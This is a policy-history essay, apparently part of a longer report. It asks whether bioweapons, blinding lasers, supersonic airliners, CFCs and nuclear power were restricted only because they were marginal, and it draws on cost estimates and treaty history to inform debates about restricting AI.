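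Senate investigators found in 1975 that the CIA still had a small stock of the biological agents and toxins Nixon had ordered destroyed, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler notes that the agency had earlier collected such agents for assassinating foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. Nuclear weapons are no substitute for that purpose. The CIA may not have kept the stock for assassinations, though; it may simply have failed to carry out the order.

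### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came into force in March 1975. Its ban covers toxins as well as germs, but only in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In July 2001 the Bush administration turned down a protocol that would have added monitoring. According to Wampler, it did so because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and was concerned for defensive research and commercial secrets.

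The Soviet Union joined the convention and became one of the three governments that keep its official documents. Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* recounts how Soviet leaders then secretly broke the agreement and expanded their research. In 1973–74 they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director, later wrote that the whole Soviet programme employed more than 60,000 people at its height. Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

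Outsiders learned of this slowly. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected a treaty violation but didn't know the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that same year that the programme had existed.

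Soviet spending is evidence against the view that biological weapons were plainly worthless. The Council's staff wrote in 1969 that they knew of no country that considered such weapons vital, or even important, to its security. But Soviet leaders spent heavily on them, even though the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons.

The Soviets may have seen a military use that the Americans had missed or rejected. They may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. Wampler suggests that the CIA's hidden stock, statements like Rothschild's and the loose definition of defensive research led Soviet officials to suspect that the United States had never ended its own programme. Soviet biologists also had a reason to support the work, since military money paid for molecular biology in a country that had neglected genetics for decades. The large budget is therefore weaker evidence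 of military value than it looks, although scientists' lobbying alone probably couldn't have sustained a programme of this size for nearly two decades.

The American response is more informative. Officials had good reason to suspect a Soviet violation from 1980 and knew about a very large one by the early 1990s, but they did not restart their own offensive programme. In the earlier inequality, R, the loss to rivals who carry on, was close to zero for the United States, because officials already planned to deter a biological attack by other means and did not need biological weapons to match the Soviet ones. This is also why they could accept a treaty without verification, which is reasonable only for a country that would lose little if others cheated.

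So the convention is a poor precedent for restraint between rivals who both want the weapon badly. The United States saw little value in biological weapons and gave them up before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union, which apparently saw more value in them, signed the treaty and kept its programme going. In its 2024 compliance report, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes, and raised concerns about China and Iran. Russia denies having one. These are one government's findings, and the convention has no independent body to check them.

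The convention may still have done some good. The Soviet programme had to stay secret, so its managers couldn't openly sell the weapons or train large forces to use them. Most countries seem never to have built a biological arsenal, though nobody knows how many would have wanted one.

### Blinding lasers

Unlike biological weapons, laser weapons use a technology that armies depend on for other purposes. A rangefinder times a pulse of light to measure the distance to a target. A designator shines a beam on the target so that a bomb can follow the reflection. Either can damage the eyes of someone who looks into the beam.

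In the 1980s and early 1990s, several armies worked on lasers meant for use against people or the optics they look through. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for a ban, described about ten American programmes in *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). One was Stingray, a laser mounted on an armoured vehicle to find and disable enemy sights. The Army sent two prototypes to the Gulf in 1991 but did not use them in combat. The Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier could fit to a rifle, was the closest to production in 1995. The Army presented it as a weapon against optical equipment, but magnifying optics concentrate the beam, so it could also have blinded anyone looking through them.

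China had gone further in one way, because in 1995 its state arms company, Norinco, was offering a portable laser called the ZM-87 for export. Norinco advertised that the laser could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers two or three kilometres away.

The United States had resisted a treaty for years. Military lawyers argued that blinding an enemy was no worse than killing him, and officials worried that soldiers who used rangefinders would be accused of war crimes. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to support a ban. The ZM-87 also showed that American soldiers and pilots might soon be targets of blinding lasers. On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the department would prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and would support negotiations for a ban. In the same statement, the department called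 other lasers vital to the American military. The Army cancelled the rifle laser in October, and on 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted the protocol.

It's hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. But the wording of the protocol shows what the negotiators were willing to give up:

- Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It also forbids members to transfer such weapons to anyone.
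- Article 2 requires members to take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people with other lasers.
- Article 3 exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment.
- Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes.

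The protocol doesn't forbid developing, making or storing blinding lasers. It also doesn't forbid blinding as a method of warfare, although the Red Cross had wanted it to. Laser rangefinders and target designators stayed legal, and so did dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight. American troops later used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser. Lasers that burn their targets have kept improving too, and in 2014 the US Navy put one on the *USS Ponce* to shoot at drones and small boats.

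The negotiators banned only one use of military lasers and took care to protect the rest. The same conference failed to agree on new limits for landmines, which armies already used in large numbers.

### Did stigma do the work?

The low value of bioweapons and blinding lasers doesn't fully explain why they were banned. Governments don't usually write treaties against weapons merely because they are useless. It is also odd that the law of war bans a laser that would blind an enemy but leave him alive, when it allows a soldier to shoot him in the head.

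The political scientist Richard Price offers a different explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), a history of the stigma against poison gas. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before any army had them in service. Armies still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but the ban gave later critics a standard to appeal to. In the 1920s and 1930s many people thought gas would devastate cities, so they didn't condemn it because they thought it was ineffective. Other new weapons, such as submarines, had also provoked outrage, but most came to be accepted. Price argues that gas remained stigmatized because of this particular political and legal history, and that neither low utility nor fear of retaliation can explain the stigma.

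His argument is a problem for the objection because stigma can make a weapon marginal, which affects any measure of its utility. An army that never expects to use gas won't train or equip itself to use it, and its generals will then report, truthfully, that gas isn't much use to them.

A sceptic can answer that gas worked poorly against troops with masks, depended on the wind and invited retaliation. Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War that the Allies lacked, but German experts believed that the Allies probably had them too. Governments have been much more willing to use gas when their victims couldn't retaliate with it. Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Iraq against Iranians and Kurds, and Syria against its own people. The taboo seems weakest where gas is most useful, roughly as the sceptic would expect. But the United States never gassed dug-in Japanese garrisons in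 the Pacific, although its planners considered it and Japan had little ability to retaliate. So stigma, or something like it, does seem to restrain some governments even when the weapon would help, though apparently not desperate or ruthless ones.

The American papers of 1969 contain both explanations, stigma and low military value. The Council's staff wrote that a full biological arsenal would do unacceptable political damage, which would arise only because people found germ warfare repugnant. In the same sentence, they wrote that there were no military advantages to offset this damage. Stigma also slightly affected their view of the weapons' military usefulness. They thought incapacitating germs might help in a first strike on a weak enemy, but that was the kind of use that would look worst. They had deeper doubts about lethal germs, for both first use and retaliation.

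In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas concludes that restraint appears to have come from genuine moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure in a few historical cases. That seems right for blinding lasers, which campaigners got banned while several armies were still developing them. It is harder to show that moral concern could have secured this ban, or the one on bioweapons, over the opposition of a military that badly wanted to keep the weapon.

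### How marginal were they?

Biological weapons might have killed on an enormous scale, but the United States already had a good substitute in nuclear weapons, which could do that faster and more predictably. So the objection's first premise holds for the United States. It doesn't clearly hold for the Soviet Union, whose leaders acted as if nuclear weapons were not a good enough substitute. But the Soviet Union didn't give up its biological weapons, so it isn't an example of restraint.

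As far as anyone could tell in 1995, lasers built to blind people permanently had little value. Soldiers already had rifles, and they could still use dazzlers and anti-optics lasers for much of what a blinding laser might have added. This conclusion is less certain than the one about biological weapons, because armies gave up blinding lasers before learning what they could do with them.

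## Were supersonic airliners and CFCs marginal?

Supersonic airliners and CFCs are the civilian cases on the standard list, so the evidence about their value comes from airline orders, fuel figures and estimates of what substitutes would cost.

The supersonic airliner case combines three events, and only one of them, the American ban on supersonic flight over land, was clearly a restriction. The other two were the end of government funding for Boeing's aircraft and the poor sales of Concorde, which entered service in 1976 and sold to only two airlines.

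### Boeing's aircraft

Britain and France announced in November 1962 that they would build Concorde together. Within days Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warned President Kennedy that the United States could lose 50,000 jobs and $4 billion in income if it didn't build its own supersonic airliner. Kennedy launched an American programme the following June. The FAA forecast a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, and airlines placed orders for 122 of the American ones, according to HistoryLink, an online history of Washington State. These orders reserved places in the production queue but did not commit the airlines to buy.

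People with less at stake were more doubtful. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST [supersonic transport] program." *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a chapter written in the 1970s and later put online, quotes this and many other official papers, but it openly sides with the scientists who fought the project.

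Kennedy had asked for an aircraft that weighed 350,000 pounds and cost about as much to run as an ordinary jet. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, then found the machinery was too heavy. The FAA could accept a less economical aircraft of the original size, build a larger and louder one, or cancel. It chose the larger one, which grew to 750,000 pounds. An unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

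A sonic boom is a shock wave that people hear as a bang along the whole supersonic part of the route, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. The booms raised the air pressure by an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot, and by the end only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them. Boeing's larger aircraft would have raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot at cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

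It would also have burned 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat for each mile, about twice as much as a Boeing 747. Between New York and London, it would have used about 85 extra gallons a seat, which would have cost an airline about $10 at 1971 prices and about $75 at 1980 prices. So fuel alone probably didn't make the aircraft hopeless in 1971, though it would have within a decade.

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner in early 1969. A panel of officials found "a large element of doubt" about whether it could compete with ordinary jets. A second group, led by Richard Garwin, a physicist who also sat on the committee that advised against germ weapons, recommended ending government support. Nixon went ahead anyway because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport.

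Congress ended the supersonic airliner programme after a public campaign against its noise and expense. The House voted 215 to 204 against further funding in March 1971, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported. The Senate rejected [$134 million for two prototypes](https://scorecard.lcv.org).

The League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) counted a vote against that money as a vote for the environment. The House reversed its position in May by 201 to 195, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, but the Senate refused the money again a week later.

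By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion. Congress had not banned anything, and Boeing was free to continue with its own money or a bank loan. Nixon accurately wrote in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971) that Congress had "declined to continue helping fund this development". No private investor took over, which suggests that few people expected the aircraft to earn back its cost.

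The objection's first premise therefore holds for Boeing's aircraft even without hindsight, because the unfavourable estimates came before the vote. But the episode is also slight evidence against the idea that competition makes a technology unstoppable. Kennedy and Nixon both backed the aircraft for fear of foreign rivals, yet Congress dropped it while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were still building theirs. One of Nixon's panels had already judged Concorde's prospects very doubtful. In the earlier inequality, R (the loss to rivals who carry on) looked large in 1963 and small by 1969, because officials had learned more about what the rivals were building.

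### The overland ban and Concorde

The FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, when American manufacturers no longer had a supersonic airliner to defend. The agency said it objected to the sonic boom, not the speed, but researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept.

Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde two months before the FAA banned supersonic flights over land. The timing is weaker evidence against regulation as the cause than it seems, because the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970 and the airlines could anticipate it. Many of the FAA's market forecasts had assumed flights over land, so the ban removed a large part of the expected demand.

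Concorde's record over the oceans, where the ban did not apply, is more useful. Its makers had expected to sell about 150, but only 14 entered commercial service, all with the British and French national airlines. Local opposition kept Concorde out of New York until late 1977, which hurt it on its most promising route, but no other airline bought one even after that route opened. Governments had paid for its development, so the two airlines that flew it never had to recover the full cost from passengers.

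The Soviet Union is a partial test of what would have happened without a ban. It had long overland routes, a state airline and no organised campaign against noise, yet its supersonic airliner carried passengers only until June 1978. That aircraft was unreliable, so its failure is weak evidence of what a better one could have done. In the 1990s NASA tried again with a design that would carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic or Pacific at fares only slightly above normal. The programme ended in 1999 without producing an aircraft.

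Cost seems to have been the deciding factor, but noise contributed to it. Boeing could have made a quieter aircraft only by making it smaller, which would have raised the running cost per passenger. The ban may also have discouraged engineers from working on quiet designs, and nobody knows what fifty years of that work would have achieved. Korzekwa similarly thinks that regulation stopped nuclear plants from getting cheaper.

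### The proposal to replace the ban

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The public could comment until 17 August, and the rule was still pending on 25 August, when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it. Congress is considering a bill that would set statutory deadlines for the FAA.

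The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. Airlines could fly supersonically over the United States if the boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. That is about a twelfth of the average boom in Oklahoma City and an eighteenth of what Boeing's aircraft would have produced while cruising. Aircraft could meet the limit by flying only a little faster than sound at high altitude, so that the atmosphere bends the shock wave upward before it reaches the ground.

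Boeing's design would still be illegal over land under the new rule. The rule would permit a different aircraft that avoids most of the harm, and the FAA had said in 1973 that such an aircraft might one day be possible.

The proposal still shows that a restriction on a marginal good can come under pressure once someone expects to profit from that good. The ban lasted 53 years while few companies wanted to break it, so its survival is poor evidence that it could have withstood a determined industry. It is unclear how much the industry would gain. The FAA's summary of costs and benefits quantifies only the savings from processing fewer special permits, about $2.4 million.

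### What depended on CFCs

CFCs were much more widely used than supersonic aircraft. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. By the mid-1980s the world used more than a million tonnes a year. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) of the American rules has separate studies of rigid and flexible foam, car air conditioning, refrigeration, solvents and the gas that hospitals used to sterilise equipment.

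An industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, said that about $28 billion a year in American goods and services and some 700,000 jobs depended on CFCs. The refrigerators, air conditioners and other equipment already in use were worth well over $100 billion. Shops, hospitals and much of the food supply rely on cold storage.

The chemicals themselves were cheap. National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) gives a price of about $2,250 a tonne. American producers made a little over 300,000 tonnes in 1986, worth about $700 million at that price, or a fortieth of the $28 billion. If the price had tripled and users had passed on the whole increase, the goods would have cost about 5% more on average. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) likewise found that CFCs made up only a small part of what consumers paid, except in some foam products.

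The lobby's figures therefore measure what would be lost if nothing could replace CFCs, while the 5% is closer to what would be lost if a substitute cost three times as much. Refrigeration was central to the economy either way. The argument in the 1980s was about how soon manufacturers could get a replacement gas and how much it would cost.

### What people expected a phase-out to cost

Early estimates of the cost of limiting CFCs were modest. In *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, Palmer and Quinn (1981) calculated that holding American production at its 1980 level would cost the economy at most $342 million over the decade. But scarcity would raise CFC prices, transferring up to twelve times that amount from CFC users and their customers to other parts of the economy. Some makers of foam packaging might go out of business.

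Here k, the beneficiary's share of the loss, can be greater than one, because users stood to lose more than the country as a whole, while producers could gain from the shortage. Users therefore had a strong reason to fight even a restriction that costs the country little. The United States later recovered some of the producers' gain through a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which raised $360 million in 1990 and over $1 billion in 1994, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. The tax also applied to imported goods made with the chemicals, so foreign manufacturers could not undercut American ones by continuing to use them.

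In May 1987, four months before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a White House economist compared the costs and benefits of restricting CFCs. According to *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), industry expected a freeze on CFCs to cost the United States about $1 billion by 2000. By the EPA's higher estimates, a freeze followed by a 20% cut would cost at most $13 billion. The same measures would prevent nearly a million skin cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. Moore put the benefits at about 100 times the cost.

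The ratio is based on long-range forecasts of ozone loss and the assumption that people would not protect themselves by staying out of the sun. Even so, the measures would have been worth taking at many times the cost. On these figures, D, the harm prevented, was so large that the American government could have justified restricting CFCs even if they weren't marginal. We don't know whether it would have accepted a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, because it never had to decide.

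Cost estimates rose as governments moved from cuts to a full phase-out. The National Academies put the cost at about $2 billion a year for the United States and $6.3 billion for the world, assuming substitutes would cost two or three times as much as CFCs. The highest estimate came from *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposed the policy. It estimated that American owners of cooling equipment would pay $44.5–99.4 billion over a decade. Even $99.4 billion over ten years is less than 0.2% of American output at the time.

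Actual prices did not clearly support either side. Estimates published in May 1986, before the protocol, were much too high for the two most common CFCs but slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics. Estimates from August 1988, after the protocol, seem to have been too low. The popular claim that industry always exaggerates the cost of regulation is therefore only partly true of CFCs. It is also only partly true of regulation in general. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with results for 25 rules and found the forecasts too high for 12 and too low for 6.

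### Which substitutes existed in 1987

CFCs were easiest to replace in spray cans, where manufacturers could switch to cheap hydrocarbon gases or to pumps. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the protocol. Home air conditioners already ran on HCFC-22, a related gas that does much less damage to ozone.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Chemists knew of a promising gas, HFC-134a, but nobody made it in commercial quantities. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had studied substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980 because customers would not pay several times as much for a gas that did the same job. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Congress's audit office, the GAO, was still reviewing how the EPA checked the safety of substitutes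 after the United States had signed the Montreal Protocol.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol reflected this uncertainty. It froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then required it to fall to 20% below that level and, by 1998, to 50% below. Governments agreed to a full phase-out only in 1990, when substitutes were much closer to production, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. UNEP's technical panel had thought a phase-out would take 10 to 15 years.

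This sequence fits Drago's amendment to the objection better than the objection itself. CFCs were not fully replaceable when governments first restricted them, and the prospect of restriction gave companies a reason to finish developing replacements. But governments had good grounds to expect replacements, and they waited for firmer evidence before agreeing to end production.

Poorer countries got at least ten extra years to phase out CFCs, and from 1991 a fund financed by rich countries paid the additional costs of switching. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after rich governments had promised this money. Both countries had less to spend on new equipment and wanted many more refrigerators, so CFCs were less marginal for them than for the United States.

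### Where substitutes were poor

The Montreal Protocol covers many uses of many chemicals, and some were much harder to replace than others. If the objection is right, governments should have been most lenient about the ones that were hardest to replace.

| Use | Substitutes | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Cheap and available in the 1970s | United States banned most in 1978 |
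| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | In commercial production from about 1990 | Rich countries ended CFC production for them by 1996 |
| Asthma inhalers | New inhalers from the mid-1990s, each needing medical approval | Essential-use exemptions until the mid-2010s |
| Fumigating soil with methyl bromide | Several partial substitutes, depending on crop and soil | Critical-use exemptions from 2005 |
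| Fumigating traded goods with methyl bromide | Often none that the importing country accepts | Exempt, with no end date |

An essential use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and must have no feasible alternative. Inhalers met this test because CFCs carried the drug into the lungs, and replacing them meant reformulating and testing each medicine. Inhalers used roughly 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1990s, about 1% of total world use in 1986. American regulators ended sales of the most common CFC inhaler at the end of 2008 and of the last ones at the end of 2013. Many patients then paid more, because the new inhalers were under patent and the old ones had cheap generic versions.

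Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill insects, weeds and fungi in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It damages the ozone layer. Rich countries agreed to stop producing it by 2005, except for critical uses, where growers had no feasible alternative and a ban would seriously disrupt the market. Congress had originally set an American deadline of 2001 but moved it to 2005 after growers objected.

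The United States used about 25,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991. For 2005, the year of the supposed phase-out, it obtained exemptions for about 9,550 tonnes, or 37% of that amount. The request was so large that governments failed to agree on it at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold a special meeting in March 2004. Strawberry growers, a small industry by national standards, had won a long delay under a treaty whose deadlines refrigerator makers had to meet.

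This fits the objection so far, but the exemptions also shrank. Growers had to keep applying and show that they were looking for alternatives, and many moved to mixtures of other fumigants. The American allowance fell to about 235 tonnes for 2016, and the United States has had none since. Poor substitutes delayed the end of this use by eleven years but did not prevent it.

Fumigating traded goods is the better example for the objectors. Importing countries often require treatment with methyl bromide to keep out pests, and governments have exempted this use from the phase-out. Such fumigation still uses around 10,000 tonnes of the chemical a year.

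Exemptions let governments restrict most uses of a technology without first finding substitutes for the hardest ones. This worked for CFCs because the hardest uses were a small part of the total. If most of a technology's value comes from uses that have no substitute, the same rule would exempt nearly everything.

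## What do nuclear power phase-outs show?

Advocates of restricting AI cite nuclear power more than any other case when critics object that people give up only marginal goods. Few people in 1970 thought industrial countries could do without nuclear power for long. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, as Heninger (2023) notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on what stopping AI would do to society. Germany and Italy closed working reactors, and Austria refused to switch on a finished one.

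### How countries gave it up

In Germany and Italy, the governments decided to stop using nuclear power. Germany's anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s with protests against a plant planned at Wyhl, in the south-west, and later gave rise to the Green Party. No reactor construction began after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to close existing plants gradually, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their lives. A few months later a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and huge protests followed in Germany. Merkel's government closed eight of the 17 reactors almost at once and gave the rest until 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. The owners had sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

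In a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three technical questions, including whether the national government could overrule a town that refused a nuclear plant. According to AI Impacts, the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each. None of the questions required closing a reactor, but Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, and in 2011, after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

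Austria banned nuclear power before using any. It had finished its first plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, but 50.5% of voters rejected opening it in a November 1978 referendum. Parliament then passed the ban, and the plant never ran. Hydropower already supplied most of Austria's electricity, and a coal-fired station was built nearby to replace the plant's expected output. Abandoning the plant was expensive, but Austria had never depended on nuclear power.

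The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors without ever deciding to. Local protesters blocked individual plants from the early 1960s, but their organisations could not defeat the industry nationally. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Only two reactors begun since 1978 have been finished, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists planned this outcome or regulators had no reason to care whether plants were built.

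### What the German closures cost

The most detailed estimate for Germany comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They compared the output of German power stations in two scenarios, one with the reactor closures that followed Fukushima and one without. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022), a summary for general readers, explains the method. The economists used data on electricity production, prices and emissions from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model, which predicts each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, coal and gas prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid.

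Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for the extra wind and solar power Germany built in response. The economists put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths. They concluded that a policymaker would have to considerably overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

An earlier version of the paper put the cost at $12 billion a year. AI Impacts reports the components:

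- $1.6 billion in additional operating costs
- $1.8 billion in climate damage
- 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution
- a gain of $0.2 billion from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents

These add up to $12 billion only if the deaths account for almost $9 billion, or about $8 million each. The published total is lower, so it is best to treat the older components as rough estimates.

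The published estimate comes to 0.1–0.3% of German output, which averaged about €3 trillion a year in the 2010s. The extra operating cost alone was about 0.04%. Customers lost more than that because wholesale prices rose, but part of their loss went to the owners of the remaining plants.

Other estimates vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that also uses hourly data, finds that Germany could have avoided 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 5,800 deaths by keeping its reactors. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives 950 million tonnes and 24,000 deaths up to March 2026. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, but even unbiased estimates could differ a lot, because nobody can observe which power stations would have run less if the reactors had stayed open. The toll is much higher if the reactors would have displaced coal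 than if they would have displaced gas or added to exports.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people could easily picture a nuclear accident but could not trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. If so, many of the people harmed by the phase-out didn't know it had harmed them. This makes Germany weaker evidence that a public will accept a large loss, since little of the loss was visible.

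### The American estimate

AI Impacts estimates that the United States forgoes about $16 billion a year in direct savings because new nuclear plants are too expensive to build. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

4 billion megawatt-hours a year × 20% × $20 per megawatt-hour = $16 billion a year

The 4 billion is total American electricity production. The 20% is the share of that which could plausibly move from coal to nuclear without rebuilding the grid, judging by how fast gas and wind have replaced coal. The $20 is how much cheaper nuclear power could be than coal under different regulation, and it is the least certain of the three figures.

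Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts study, derives the $20 in two ways. The first uses a claim by Jack Devanney, who wrote a book blaming regulation for the industry's failure, that reactors could produce electricity for as little as $30 per megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. The second starts from $150, which is within the range that the investment bank Lazard gives for new American reactors. Construction accounts for about 80% of this, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of what Americans pay, so at Korean prices the $120 would fall to $30 and the total to $60. Lazard's range for coal is $70–160.

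Neither route is strong. Devanney's figures date from 2014 and support his own thesis. South Korean firms have built similar reactors one after another for decades, and a more lenient regulator would not by itself give American firms that experience. Using coal as the comparison also makes the saving look larger. Coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity by 2022, so the calculation assumes all of it is replaced, and gas was already displacing it. Heninger himself says the direct saving compared with gas would be marginal. The true figure could therefore be close to zero.

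The indirect benefits look larger. Heninger estimates that replacing that much coal with nuclear power would prevent about $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 deaths a year, while replacing gas would prevent $20 billion in damage and 2,000 deaths. At $8 million a death, preventing the 20,000 coal deaths would be worth $160 billion a year, ten times the direct saving. But that death estimate is based on 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is probably too high for modern American coal plants with good filters.

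The only cost estimate for Italy comes from politicians. The pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 said that giving up nuclear power had cost more than €50 billion, or roughly €2.4 billion for each year since the referendum.

| Estimate | Amount a year | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, full social cost (Jarvis and colleagues) | €3–8 billion | 0.1–0.3% |
| Germany, operating costs only (AI Impacts, from the earlier version) | $1.6 billion | 0.04% |
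| United States, direct saving over coal (AI Impacts) | $16 billion | Under 0.1% |
| United States, direct saving plus climate damage (AI Impacts) | $46 billion | About 0.2% |
| Italy, the 2008 government's claim | €2.4 billion | About 0.15% |

Even if the United States had also lost the full $160 billion in lives, the total would be under 1% of output. The lowest serious estimate for American railways in 1890 was about 3% of output. Experts expected nuclear power to be central, but it turned out to be fairly marginal, at least in monetary terms.

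### Did the substitutes make it easy?

Barnett and colleagues reply that other sources of electricity cost nearly the same, which is about right for market prices. Closing the reactors did not force Germany or Italy to ration electricity, and factories kept running.

The reply is weaker once we count the harm from the substitutes. Coal smoke kills people, and on the German estimates those deaths cost several times as much as the extra fuel. A substitute can therefore be nearly as good for the buyer but much worse for society. These deaths count against the objection if it means that people never accept a large loss. They hardly count against it if it means that the people who decide never accept a large loss to themselves, because ministers and electricity companies did not bear this one.

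Italy also had an unusual substitute for its own reactors. It imported nuclear power from neighbouring countries and became one of Europe's largest consumers of such electricity. Because France kept its reactors, Italians could give up theirs and still keep part of the benefit.

### How much was restriction and how much was cost?

Much of the stagnation of nuclear power in the United States may have come from weak demand for new plants rather than from a ban. Electricity demand had been doubling about every ten years, but its growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Interest rates also rose, which especially hurt nuclear plants because they are expensive to build and cheap to fuel. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. They had placed those orders before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident can't explain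 why orders stopped.

Construction costs have risen since 1970 in most countries with reactors, with South Korea the main exception. Flamanville 3, in France, took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original budget, even though French governments wanted it. This suggests that a supportive government isn't enough to make reactors cheap, though very strict rules may have spread from country to country, and Heninger thinks something like the American increase happened in many places.

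The effects of regulation and cost are hard to separate because, as Korzekwa argued, regulation kept reactors from getting cheaper. Without a good estimate of how many reactors the United States would have built under milder regulation, the American case is a weak example of restriction.

The German closures are much cleaner evidence. A reactor's largest expense is its construction, and these were already built. Lazard estimates that an existing American plant produces electricity for about $29 per megawatt-hour, less than the low end of its range for new coal or gas plants. German plants had somewhat different costs, and some would have needed expensive repairs, but Merkel's government had just extended their lives because they were worth running. It then closed them for political reasons, over the objections of the companies that operated them.

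### Heninger's argument

Heninger thinks AI could stall undramatically, as nuclear power did in the United States. A regulator made reactors uneconomical, and the economy still grew because other industries kept innovating. But someone who learned in 1978 that the country would complete no newly started reactor until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, assuming that only something dramatic could stop the power source of the future. Heninger is responding to people who expect a world without advanced AI to be grim, and to others, including Matthew Barnett, later of Mechanize, who had argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state.

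He concedes that nuclear regulation "probably did slow US economic growth" over those 45 years, but does not say by how much. In a footnote, he refers to his estimate of the direct value forgone and adds that cheaper electricity would probably have brought indirect benefits too.

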